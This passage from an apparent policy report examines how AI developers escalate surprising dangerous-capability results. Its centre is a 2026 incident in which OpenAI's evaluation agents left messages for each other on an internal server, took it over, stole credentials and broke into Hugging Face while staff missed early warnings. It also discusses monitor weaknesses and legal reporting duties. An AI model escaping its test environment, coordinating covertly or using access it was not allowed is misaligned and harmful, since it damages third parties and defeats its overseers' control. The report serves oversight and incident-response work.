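Meta comes closer, because it compares each model with an expectation, but its governance rules do not specify whom an evaluator should notify of a surprise or how soon. It has promised to update the relevant authorities faster if it identifies an unprecedentedly rapid gain in capability, but that promise does not cover the period before it is sure. The emergency procedures that Stelling and colleagues found in Anthropic's old policy cover pausing training, responding to security incidents and restricting access, but not results that are still being checked. Google DeepMind scored zero even for escalating incidents.

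A developer could fill the gap with a one-sentence rule. Anyone who sees a model pass a dangerous task that the team gave it less than a 10% chance of passing would have to notify three named people within an hour, before starting to check the result. A carefully written rule would keep the number of false notices manageable. Suppose a model cannot do 40 such tasks but has a 5% chance of a false pass on each run. One run per task would produce two false notices on average, but ten runs per task would produce about 16, even if the team sent only one notice per task. A cybersecurity lead could handle 16, but that is too many for a chief executive, so the first notice should normally go no higher than the lead's level.

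### How the frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a risk-management organisation, assessed the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria. They took the criteria from a proposal that adapts risk management from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company from 0%, for no mention of a practice, to 100%, for an exemplary commitment, and gave vague promises lower scores than firm ones. One researcher made the first assessment of the governance criteria, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

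One criterion is whether the company has defined escalation procedures for incidents. The table also gives scores for two related criteria: whether the company has a protocol for deciding if a model may go ahead, and whether it has a system for reporting risks to senior management and the board.

| Company | Escalation in incidents | Go-ahead decisions | Reporting to management and board |
|---|---|---|---|
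| NVIDIA | 75% | 50% | 10% |
| Anthropic | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| G42 | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| xAI | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 25% | 75% | 75% |
| Amazon | 25% | 75% | 50% |
| Magic | 25% | 50% | 10% |
| Meta | 10% | 75% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| Microsoft | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| Naver | 0% | 50% | 10% |
| Cohere | 0% | 10% | 0% |

NVIDIA came first on escalation because it commits to regular safety drills that test its emergency plans. xAI describes its responses in some detail but leaves each step to its own discretion. Meta and Microsoft scored well on go-ahead decisions but poorly on escalation, so their frameworks gave a much better explanation of how to decide whether to deploy a model than of how to pass on bad news quickly.

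The scores cover published commitments, so a company with good private procedures could still score zero. They also don't measure whether the procedures work. Meta's score predates its current framework, and SaferAI assessed G42's framework after helping to write it. Escalation counts for only about 1.6% of a company's overall score, so a company can have a high total even if its evaluators don't know whom to call. The escalation criterion covers incidents and doesn't score how companies handle surprising test results.

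### OpenAI's misalignment protocol

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI concluded that the behaviour of AI agents does not always fit its usual categories of safety and security incident, and that recognising it can require several kinds of specialist. It is therefore adding a misalignment protocol to its incident response plan. OpenAI described four parts of the protocol in its technical report on the incident, but was still working out much of the detail.

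As the first part of the protocol, OpenAI is deciding which behaviours staff must escalate and what response each level of severity requires. Its examples include attempts to get past a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents and bypassing another company's security controls. For training runs, it plans similar thresholds to separate cases that need immediate containment from those it can correct during the run or before the next one.

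OpenAI is building on its existing notification procedures so that staff assess each monitoring alert or employee report and pass it to the right people.

OpenAI also promises clearer ownership, saying it will specify which teams must take part in a response, including security and safety staff. This does not go as far as naming an owner, which matters because an evaluator working in the middle of the night needs a particular person on call, with a deputy.

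OpenAI intends to clarify who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, impose containment, coordinate notices to affected outsiders, and approve a return to normal work. Deciding who can approve that return deserves as much care as deciding who can order a pause. If a team delayed by the pause can lift it alone, it has a reason to interpret the evidence optimistically.

The protocol applies to how a model behaves, so it would cover the invented case if the transcript showed the model breaking out of its test environment. It would not obviously cover a model that followed every rule but was far better at hacking than anyone expected. OpenAI could use the same four parts for surprising capability results, with the gap between forecast and result as one of the triggers.

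### Disagreement over the word "Critical"

Even clear authority to decide is of limited use when the people who hold it cannot agree on what a threshold means. Nolan (2026) asked in a July Fortune article, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models ...*, whether the models that broke into Hugging Face had reached OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity. If they had, OpenAI's framework required it to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

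A model reaches the level if it can exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" across many well-protected systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI thought the internal model appeared to meet the criteria. Tyler Johnson, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, said a plain reading supported this, because the models had worked independently over a weekend and combined several unknown flaws. But he acknowledged that the words "of all severity levels" left room for dispute, because they might require a more serious kind of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control of the core of an operating system. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the break-in was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

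OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold. A spokesperson said the company was reviewing the incident with outside advisers, with oversight from its Safety and Security Committee.

People could agree on every fact about the break-in and still reach different conclusions. One might think a single serious flaw is enough, while another might think the model must show it can exploit flaws at every level. They might also disagree about how many systems count as "many", or whether Hugging Face was well protected. More testing cannot settle these disagreements because they are about what the words mean. The wording matters more because OpenAI repeated it almost exactly in the top cybersecurity tier of its May 2026 framework.

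OpenAI later called Astra the first model it had placed at the Critical level, so it had not given the Hugging Face prototype that label. Astra's test results included full control of a well-protected operating system, which is close to the evidence that Johnson suspected the threshold might demand. OpenAI may have had good reasons to treat the two models differently, but the wording alone does not show them.

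A similar dispute had arisen over GPT-5.3-Codex in February. Critics said its High rating for cybersecurity required safeguards against misaligned behaviour during large-scale internal use. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" the ability to work independently for long periods, an ability it said the model had not shown.

Developers can prevent some of these arguments by adding worked examples to each threshold before anyone has a result to defend. They can also name the person who interprets the wording and choose a default for unclear cases. A suitable default could be to treat a model that meets a reasonable reading of the definition as having reached the threshold until someone resolves the question. This would follow OpenAI's practice of acting when it cannot rule out that a model has reached a threshold. The evaluation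 lead can present the evidence for each reading separately, so that leaders can see whether they disagree about the model or about the wording.

### A first notice

In the invented case, the first full notice could go to the cybersecurity lead, the security officer on duty and the head of safety:

- Subject: Unconfirmed pass on the network-attack task. This is a provisional notice, not an alarm.
- Seen: The grader recorded a pass at 4:40 a.m. This was the model's first run on the task.
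- Forecast: We gave the model a 5% chance of having this ability.
- Confidence: We now put that chance at roughly 40%. A leaked string, human help or cheating could also explain the pass.
- Done: We have saved the checkpoint, settings and logs, and confirmed that the string was correct.
- Pending: We will read the transcript, check who logged in overnight and rerun the task on a rebuilt network.
- Paused: Security has stopped all use of this checkpoint on company systems. Training continues.
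- Who knows: The three of you and four members of the evaluation team.
- Decision needed: Head of safety, please decide by noon whether to pause neighbouring checkpoints too.
- Next update: 6 p.m. today, even if we have learned nothing new.

The notice requests one decision from one person, so busy people are less likely to assume that somebody else is dealing with it.

The line about who knows lets recipients see whom they can talk to and helps the team send corrections to everyone who saw the original. The team promises to write again at six because a recipient who hears nothing may assume that the problem has gone away. If the team later concludes that the model has reached a threshold, it should send a new message with a different subject line, because recipients could easily miss that conclusion in the fifth reply to a provisional notice.

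### Limiting the spread of dangerous detail

The notice leaves out how the model carried out the attack. A transcript may contain a working exploit for a flaw that nobody has fixed, or instructions that would help someone make a biological weapon. Most recipients can make their decisions without the transcript, and somebody could steal any extra copy or forward it by mistake.

Meta applies a similar limit to its public framework, which describes the attacks and accidents that worry the company but leaves out the full list of steps and abilities involved, because Meta is still working out how to balance openness with security. Meta also promises to explain, as far as it safely can, why it removes any material from its reports on individual models. A team can do the same in an internal notice by stating that it has left out the method and naming the person who controls access to it.

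The evaluation team should therefore keep the transcript in a restricted store and record who opens it. OpenAI already gives only authorised staff access to unreleased models and reviews their permissions regularly. It notes that nobody can fully study the risk from nuclear weapons outside a classified setting, so someone with a government clearance may need to read some results.

Too much secrecy would make the result impossible to challenge. If only the people who built the test can read the transcript, the Safety Advisory Group or its equivalent has to take their word for what happened. A developer can avoid this by choosing reviewers in each dangerous field and arranging their access before a surprising result occurs. The chief executive and the board can then receive a plain summary, along with a statement from a reviewer who has seen the evidence but did not produce it.

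The team also has to keep its messages away from the model. OpenAI reports that on 19 July, agents at the company used stolen credentials to read 956 entries in a service that stores passwords and keys. A model with that kind of access could read a notice listing the remaining checks and prepare for them. The team in the invented case should not send its notice through any system that the checkpoint was able to reach overnight.

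## How early warnings were handled in the 2026 incidents

OpenAI's staff noticed signs of trouble three times before the company's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Each time, the models carried on or soon started again. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report and a shorter account published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The last column counts the days until 11 July, when the models first obtained secret credentials from Hugging Face's servers.

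| Warning | Who had it | What followed | Days left |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team | OpenAI describes no decision | 46 |
| 27 June | On-call responders | The evaluation continued | 14 |
| 5 July | Incident responders and their leaders | OpenAI rebuilt a server and resumed evaluations on 7 July | 6 |

### Late May: a team sees the message board

The message board began with a broken task. On 8 May, during a training run, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using Google Drive files it could not reach. It tried to make Artifactory, an internal server that supplied agents with software packages, fetch the files. The attempt failed but left a file on the server. Four days later, another agent lacked a file it needed and left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. More agents found the notes and added their own.

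On 26 May, agents got Artifactory to send requests to the internet for them. That evening, agents also used Hugging Face users' access tokens that were exposed online. They did this through a separate web service, and wrote to Hugging Face under a user's account. OpenAI has found no evidence that this led to the July break-in.

Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and noticed agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to. OpenAI does not name the team or say whom it told. Almost six weeks later, the leaders of the security response still did not know about the board.

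The team may have taken what it saw for ordinary cheating. OpenAI says that most cheating in training consists of finding answers on public websites or in old versions of code, and that its engineers constantly patch such shortcuts. One more agent looking something up online might not have stood out. But agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart were leaving each other messages, and agents without internet access had found a way to get online. Those two facts would have been enough for a notice to the security team. Anyone who then examined the outgoing traffic could have found the activity on Hugging Face.

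An early response would also have affected the next model. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) reconstructed events from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. According to his timeline, OpenAI began training a new, "highly persistent" model on 11 June, with access to Artifactory and to the messages earlier models had left there. This appears to be the model that later led the attack. OpenAI confirms that the agents that rebuilt the board in July had trained while the first board was in use. It also found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply during one of the training runs behind that model.

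If someone had closed the board in late May, the new model would have started training without it. It might still have learned similar habits, because OpenAI found agents improvising other channels.

### 27 June: on-call staff let the evaluation continue

On the evening of 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym evaluation exploited a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory and created two administrator accounts for themselves. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, a systematic search of a network for services that accept connections. Responders traced it to the evaluation and worked out that the agents were using Artifactory to leave messages for one another and to reach other machines. Even so, the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

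ExploitGym tests models on attacking software, so a port sweep could understandably look like part of the task. The message board is harder to explain that way, since no task required the agents to communicate with one another.

The staff also seem to have missed the new administrator accounts, because OpenAI's account does not mention responders finding an unauthorised user until 5 July. A list of the server's administrators would have shown that the agents already controlled it. Agents first ran their own code on the server on 29 June and kept using the server until it failed on 4 July.

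With the illustrative losses used earlier, 50 for a missed danger and 1 for a short pause, the on-call staff should have let the run continue only if they were about 98% sure it was safe. If the alert had counted as severe enough to page someone, OpenAI's current 30-minute rule would probably have led to a pause, because staff had confirmed that the activity was real.

Even without pausing the run, the on-call staff could have sent the incident leaders two sentences about the message board and their reasons for letting the run continue. That record could have helped the leaders eight days later, when they were dealing with the same server.

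### 5 to 7 July: OpenAI repairs the server and restarts the agents

The agents' heavy use made Artifactory unavailable late on 4 July. When an alert went out the next day, responders opened a security incident and found an unauthorised user, unauthorised file stores and scripts that could run commands on the server. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt server running less than six hours after opening the incident. They also blocked the route the agents had used to become administrators and reported the flaw to Artifactory's maker, JFrog.

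The attackers were OpenAI's own agents, and cyber evaluations restarted on 7 July, so that response, which would have suited an attacker who had gone away, was not enough. METR found that the new experiments launched tens of thousands of agents across several models. By just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents had reached the internet again through the rebuilt server, and that afternoon they had a new message board.

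OpenAI says the board and its significance "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for the response. Yet one team had seen the board in May, and the on-call staff had described it on 27 June. Rebuilding the server wiped the board, so nobody would have found it on the new one. But OpenAI had preserved the old server's storage, and searching that copy, or past alerts involving Artifactory, could have brought the information together.

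The leaders' ignorance of the message board does not fully explain the restart, because they already knew that agents under test had taken over a server. Jake Williams, a security specialist who works with the advisory firm IANS, argues in the firm's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) that the security team knew agents were exploiting Artifactory and failed to add monitoring that would detect further exploits. He calls this "nothing short of negligence". As an outsider, Williams didn't know what the team had discussed, but his criticism holds even if nobody on the team had heard of the message board.

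Before restarting, OpenAI could have asked an alignment researcher to read the transcripts of the agents that had taken over the server. It could also have run a few dozen agents for a day or two while someone watched their network traffic. A small trial might have missed a rare behaviour. But agents in the full launch gained unauthorised internet access within about a day, and Hugging Face did not lose its first credentials until more than three days later, so staff looking for a repeat would have had time to catch one.

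### 11 to 20 July: Hugging Face notices first

OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July, and nobody at OpenAI noticed at the time. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI did not learn that its agents were involved until a week after the breach (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

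By 17 July, different people at OpenAI knew that agents had reached the internet, built a message board and taken over a server. Someone who knew all three facts might have asked whether the intruder at Hugging Face was one of OpenAI's own models. The obvious way to check would have been to search outgoing traffic for connections to Hugging Face. The search would have come too late to prevent the breach, but the agents were still attacking OpenAI's network.

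The next alert, about unusual use of Artifactory credentials, came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. At 14:43, agents stole the credentials that opened OpenAI's store of passwords and keys, some of them for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. By 15:59 they had full control of the machine running Artifactory, and at 16:48 an agent created another administrator account. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert.

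If OpenAI had applied its current time limits to this alert, it would have notified staff by 12:33 and expected a pause by 13:03, an hour and forty minutes before the theft. But the responders first had to work out which runs were responsible. OpenAI is now building a tool that can halt evaluations by type of task or agent, which would let staff act before tracing an alert to particular runs.

The two companies discovered the link almost by accident. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own intrusion. It told OpenAI that its investigation had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same storage account. OpenAI publicly disclosed its part the next day (OpenAI, 2026).

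OpenAI then needed time to find everything it had to shut down. By 23 July, staff reported that they had stopped all work involving the family of internal research models, but on 29 July they found another checkpoint from that family and shut it down too. A developer that keeps a current list of where each checkpoint is running could complete a pause much sooner.

### Would the present monitoring have prevented it?

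OpenAI claims that its present monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. For example, one agent that was about to run code on Hugging Face's system wrote in its reasoning that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm", but carried on after another agent told it to go ahead.

However, OpenAI tested the monitoring on an incident that it already understood. During its investigation, it improved its monitor's ability to detect the kinds of behaviour involved. If the deployed system includes those improvements, its success on the July runs is weak evidence that it would catch an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate. A monitor that paged staff about every odd transcript would also have caught this incident, but staff would soon have started ignoring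 its alerts.

OpenAI's claim of "more than a day" is also consistent with a slow response. The agents set up their second message board about two and a half days before Hugging Face lost its first credentials, so the claim could be true even if the monitor had missed the board's first 36 hours.

Paging the security team would have helped only if the team had then stopped the runs. Staff had received alerts on 27 June and 5 July, investigated both, and either let the evaluation continue or soon restarted the work. The new monitoring might have given them clearer evidence, including the agents' stated intentions, but they would still have needed something like the 30-minute rule to make them pause the runs.

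Before the incident, OpenAI had such monitors on many of its large training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these evaluations. It had turned off several safeguards so that the tests would measure the models' full ability. That goal is a good reason to remove filters that block a model's answers, but a monitor that only reads the transcript and alerts staff need not lower the score.

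Months earlier, two employees had told executives in emails that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (2026), a report from The New York Times. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees say the company added no further security measures.

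The newspaper saw the messages, but the employees spoke anonymously, and a few emails may not show everything the executives considered. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. Still, if OpenAI is right about what its current monitoring would have caught, the employees had identified one of the main weaknesses before it caused any damage.

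### Who has examined OpenAI's response

OpenAI accepts some of the blame, though its two accounts differ in how much. In the technical report, it says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. In the shorter account, it says they "should have" and that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. The stronger wording fits the events better, because by 27 June staff knew that supposedly isolated agents were communicating and using a shared server to reach other machines, which was reason enough to stop one evaluation.

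The independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research did not cover these decisions. According to Redwood Research, the agreement with OpenAI limited the investigation to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in the attack. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned changes. Almost all the data dated from 7 to 13 July, after the three early warnings, so the investigators could show what the agents did with the second chance OpenAI gave them.

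The security company CrowdStrike was one of the outside advisers on OpenAI's own review and helped validate the key findings, which makes serious mistakes in the technical account less likely. But the public has only OpenAI's description of what its staff knew, and none of the messages they exchanged at the time. OpenAI says it is separately reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents in training and evaluation.

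Outside authorities may obtain more information. CyberScoop reports that 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August asking for further details, and that Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, other states have asked the company to preserve internal documents. The on-call staff's notes from 27 June would be especially useful because they could show whether the staff thought the activity was harmless, thought the test's rules allowed it, or believed they lacked the authority to stop it.

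The people judging OpenAI also know the outcome. The on-call staff may have dealt with many alerts that June, most of them harmless, but OpenAI has not published the number. If one alert in 200 was serious, letting a run continue would usually have turned out well, though a short pause might have disrupted so little that it was justified every time. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents of misbehaviour systematically. If those logs also included alerts that staff had dismissed, investigators could estimate how often staff were right to dismiss them.

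### Late discoveries at Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's staff appear to have had no early warning to pass on. The company found its April breach roughly three months later, and only by reviewing old transcripts. It began that review two days after OpenAI's public disclosure and announced its findings on 30 July.

The timing suggests that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look, which would make it the most useful warning Anthropic received that summer. The evidence had been in Anthropic's transcripts since the spring. Anthropic might have found it much earlier by routinely reviewing a sample of each month's cyber runs and searching for connections to outside systems.

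Google's case came from a test in May, and the company publicly confirmed it in September. Google may have found the problem well before then, so the gap of about four months is only an upper limit on how long discovery took. Anthropic's three months is the time before the company knew of its own case. These figures therefore do not show that Google was slower to notice.

OpenAI took nine days from the first theft of Hugging Face's credentials to connect the attack with its own agents, and 55 days from 26 May, when agents first got onto the internet through Artifactory. Anthropic missed its incident for longer, but OpenAI had more chances to act because its staff had already seen part of the problem.

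DT Next reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic did not know at the time that their models had escaped their test environments and attacked other systems. A lack of alerts is therefore not good evidence that a developer's tests stayed contained. Developers need to check transcripts and network records even when nothing seems wrong, and check them again when another company reports a new kind of failure.

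### Unauthorised actions and capability results

These incidents are an imperfect guide to handling an unexpected pass on a dangerous-capability evaluation, because they mainly concern what models did without permission. A monitor can watch for an agent breaking out of its test environment, because that violates a rule. A model that passes a dangerous task may have followed every rule, so the pass might not trigger a security alert, and the evaluation team may be the only people who know that anything unusual has happened.

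An evaluation team that has written down a forecast has one advantage over OpenAI's on-call staff, who had to decide on the spot whether a port sweep was normal for a hacking test. If an evaluator gave the model a 5% chance of having an ability, they can see at once that a pass needs explaining.

The OpenAI case also produced evidence of how good the model was at hacking. On 26 June, agents found and exploited a previously unknown flaw in a commercial product, and by 6 July staff understood the flaw well enough to report it to JFrog. The evidence reached OpenAI through a server failure, and no grader had recorded a pass. OpenAI does not mention anyone passing the evidence at that time to the people who judge capability thresholds. On 28 July, OpenAI said it would take the wider incident to its Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee under the Preparedness Framework once its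 review was complete.

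## Who outside the developer must be told

In the invented case, all seven people who know about the pass work for the developer. Even if the pass proves genuine, the developer would probably have no legal duty to tell anyone outside the company quickly. The laws of California, New York and the European Union set short deadlines for reporting incidents, but they require reports on capabilities mainly when a developer releases a model or on a fixed schedule.

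| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt report of a capability result alone | No | No | No |
| Recipient of incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same circumstances | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
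| Deadline runs from | Discovery | Determination that an incident occurred | Awareness that the model was involved |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first is harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The second and third are theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model, but these count only if someone dies or is injured. The fourth is a model deceiving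 its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if it does so outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A surprising pass fits none of these, but it can still reach the state by a slower route. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. These developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model. A developer that confirmed a pass the day after sending a quarterly summary could keep it to itself for three months without missing a deadline.

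The Act may not cover the checkpoint in the invented case. The California Legislature defined a frontier model by the computing power already used to train it, and a half-trained checkpoint may not have reached the threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

Two other provisions could lead a developer to disclose a result sooner. One forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. A developer that knew of a genuine pass would take a legal risk by continuing to tell the public that its models lacked the ability. The other lets the state's attorney general seek a penalty from a large developer that fails to follow its own published safety framework. If the developer had promised in its framework to tell a government body about any unexplained pass within three days, the state could enforce that promise.

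### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely follows California's SB 53. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, says the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and that the act shares some key definitions with SB 53 but has a much shorter reporting deadline. Wikipedia's article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* lists the same four kinds of incident. Delaney and colleagues point out that the New York law also requires regular reports on the risks of internal use, so a capability result can reach the state through those reports, though slowly, as in California.

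The penalties in the table come from the governor's announcement. The version that the legislature first passed set them ten times higher, at $10 million and $30 million, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*.

New York's 72-hour deadline may not produce an earlier report than SB 53's 15-day deadline, because its clock may start later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the governor's memo on the agreed changes, under which the 72 hours start when the developer has "made or reached the determination" that an incident has occurred. SB 53's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident.

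If a monitor flagged a possible incident on 2 March 2027 and staff confirmed it on 20 March, the New York report would be due on 23 March. California's SB 53 does not define "discovery", so the California report would be due on 17 March if the word means the first sign, or on 4 April if it means confirmation. A cautious developer would count from the first sign. It could then file a short report and amend it later, which SB 53 expressly allows.

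Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). An auditor might discover that a developer had ignored a surprising result, but possibly not until many months later.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Serious incidents involve death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, sets specific deadlines.

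The Code gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after becoming aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the breach is enough, so the company can't postpone the report by continuing to check. This is a better rule for uncertain cases than New York's.

The Code also comes closest to requiring a report about capability. Companies that sign it give the AI Office a Model Report, which explains why they consider a model's risks acceptable. OpenAI says it will complete a new risk assessment and then update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this explanation no longer holds, for example because further training has materially changed what the model can do. It also reviews the reports for its most capable models every six months, but considers an update unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model within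 a month.

These updates mostly concern models already on the market. Delaney and colleagues find it less clear how far the EU rules apply to models that a company uses only internally. A company must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the Act's computing threshold, but that notice covers the model's size rather than its capabilities.

### The invented case under these rules

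Suppose first that the invented case happens in 2027 and the team confirms that the pass was genuine. The model attacked only the simulated network, obeyed the rules and deceived no one. The developer then has no incident to report under any of these laws. It includes the result in its next summaries for California and New York if it has assessed the risk by then. If it releases the model, it publishes a summary of its assessment and files a Model Report in the EU. If it keeps the model for its own use, the public may never learn of a result that could put the model at the Critical level.

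Suppose the model also broke out of the simulated network and copied files from a supplier's real server. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion. California and New York would require a report only if the incident met the deception test. It might meet that test if the model had falsified its transcript to hide the break-in. The evaluation was designed to measure hacking, so the exception for tests that deliberately elicit deception probably wouldn't apply. But the developer would still have to decide whether the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and its lawyers could disagree about that.

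If the model didn't try to hide what it did, neither state's law seems to require an incident report, even though the model broke into another company. The EU deadline for reporting the breach would be five days, if the Code covers an unreleased model and the breach is serious enough. SB 53 doesn't require the developer to tell the supplier either, although a contract or a data-protection law might.

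Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, criticise SB 53 and the AI Act for usually requiring harm before a company has to report. They point out that a developer may see its model help someone with a weapon, or see a thief copy its weights, without learning what harm followed. The weight-theft rule they quote comes from SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers and includes theft that leads to property damage. SB 53's reporting rule covers only theft that leads to death or injury, so it is even narrower than they suggest.

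A developer's own procedures can also delay reporting. OpenAI describes assessing, investigating and containing an incident, then analysing whether the incident must be reported. If a company finished each step before starting the next, a five-day deadline could pass before anyone asked a lawyer. It would be safer to consult a lawyer as soon as a real system might be involved.

### Voluntary notice

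Most early notice of a capability result is therefore voluntary. A government testing institute is probably the most useful first recipient. AISI, for example, could check the result by running the checkpoint on its own simulated networks, which the developer's staff did not build. A state emergency office would have no obvious way to check it.

An outside evaluator can repeat the test but may need the developer's approval before warning anyone else. METR, for example, needed approval before publishing its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. A contract could let the evaluator report a serious finding to a named government contact without that approval, even if the developer keeps some control over publication.

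The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and capability advances. A warning could prompt other companies to rerun their tests, much as Anthropic went back through its transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure in July. But a developer might hesitate to tell competitors that its unfinished model had just made a large advance.

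The developer should tell outsiders who are affected by a run, even if the model's pass proves false. For example, if the transcript shows the model using a previously unknown flaw in a commercial product, the product's maker still needs to fix it. The developer can report the flaw without mentioning the evaluation.

### OpenAI's late disclosures

Another OpenAI case shows how voluntary disclosure can fail. In the spring of 2026, the company's agents hijacked a dormant German wiki. The public learned of this in early September from Reuters, which reported that OpenAI officials had known about it and chosen not to disclose it. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, the company said the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. OpenAI then promised to develop criteria for unauthorised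 activity that falls short of a security breach.

The explanation is somewhat persuasive if disclosure is meant to teach researchers about new kinds of misbehaviour. But it doesn't address the interests of the wiki's owner, who may not have been watching a dormant site and had little chance of finding out from anyone else.

In the second case, OpenAI's agents gained access in June to files from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days later. It would have missed a 72-hour deadline counted from when it learned of the access, and would have met a 15-day deadline only if it had learned on or after 26 August. Neither American law sets such a deadline for access to files unless the event also meets one of the definitions of a critical safety incident.

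On 16 September, six days after it told Australia, OpenAI published rules for disclosing cases in which its models misbehave. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* sets out these rules and includes six reports of such cases. OpenAI acknowledged that its previous disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*). It had often waited until it could combine several cases in one report, or had put them in the system card for a new model. One of the six cases dated from October 2025, roughly 11 months before the public heard about it.

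OpenAI also said that the industry had no shared framework with explicit standards for disclosing misalignment. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had also reported similar incidents months after they happened. A shared standard would help, but even without one, a company can tell a government that its agents have accessed that government's files.

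Under OpenAI's new rules, any employee can flag a possible case, and safety and alignment staff decide whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* says that OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases have no fixed timetable, and the Hugging Face incident would have been one, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). Even though such a case may need a long investigation, OpenAI could set a deadline for telling the people affected.

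Public reports are also a slow way to reach those people. In one of the six cases, a model looking for earnings figures searched for exposed API keys, the codes that give software access to a service, and used them without authorisation. The owner of such a key needs to replace it that day, so a report two weeks later comes too late.

Like OpenAI's internal misalignment protocol, the framework leaves out surprising capability results. The Indian Express adds that OpenAI is working on ways to report safety, security and misalignment incidents to the US government. The company could include capability results in that system before it settles the design.

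### Evaluators inside the company

In "embedded assessments", independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. One attraction is that these evaluators would not have to wait for the developer to decide whether to send a notice. Charnock and colleagues published their proposal for such assessments in September 2026, after the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly committed to hosting embedded evaluators.

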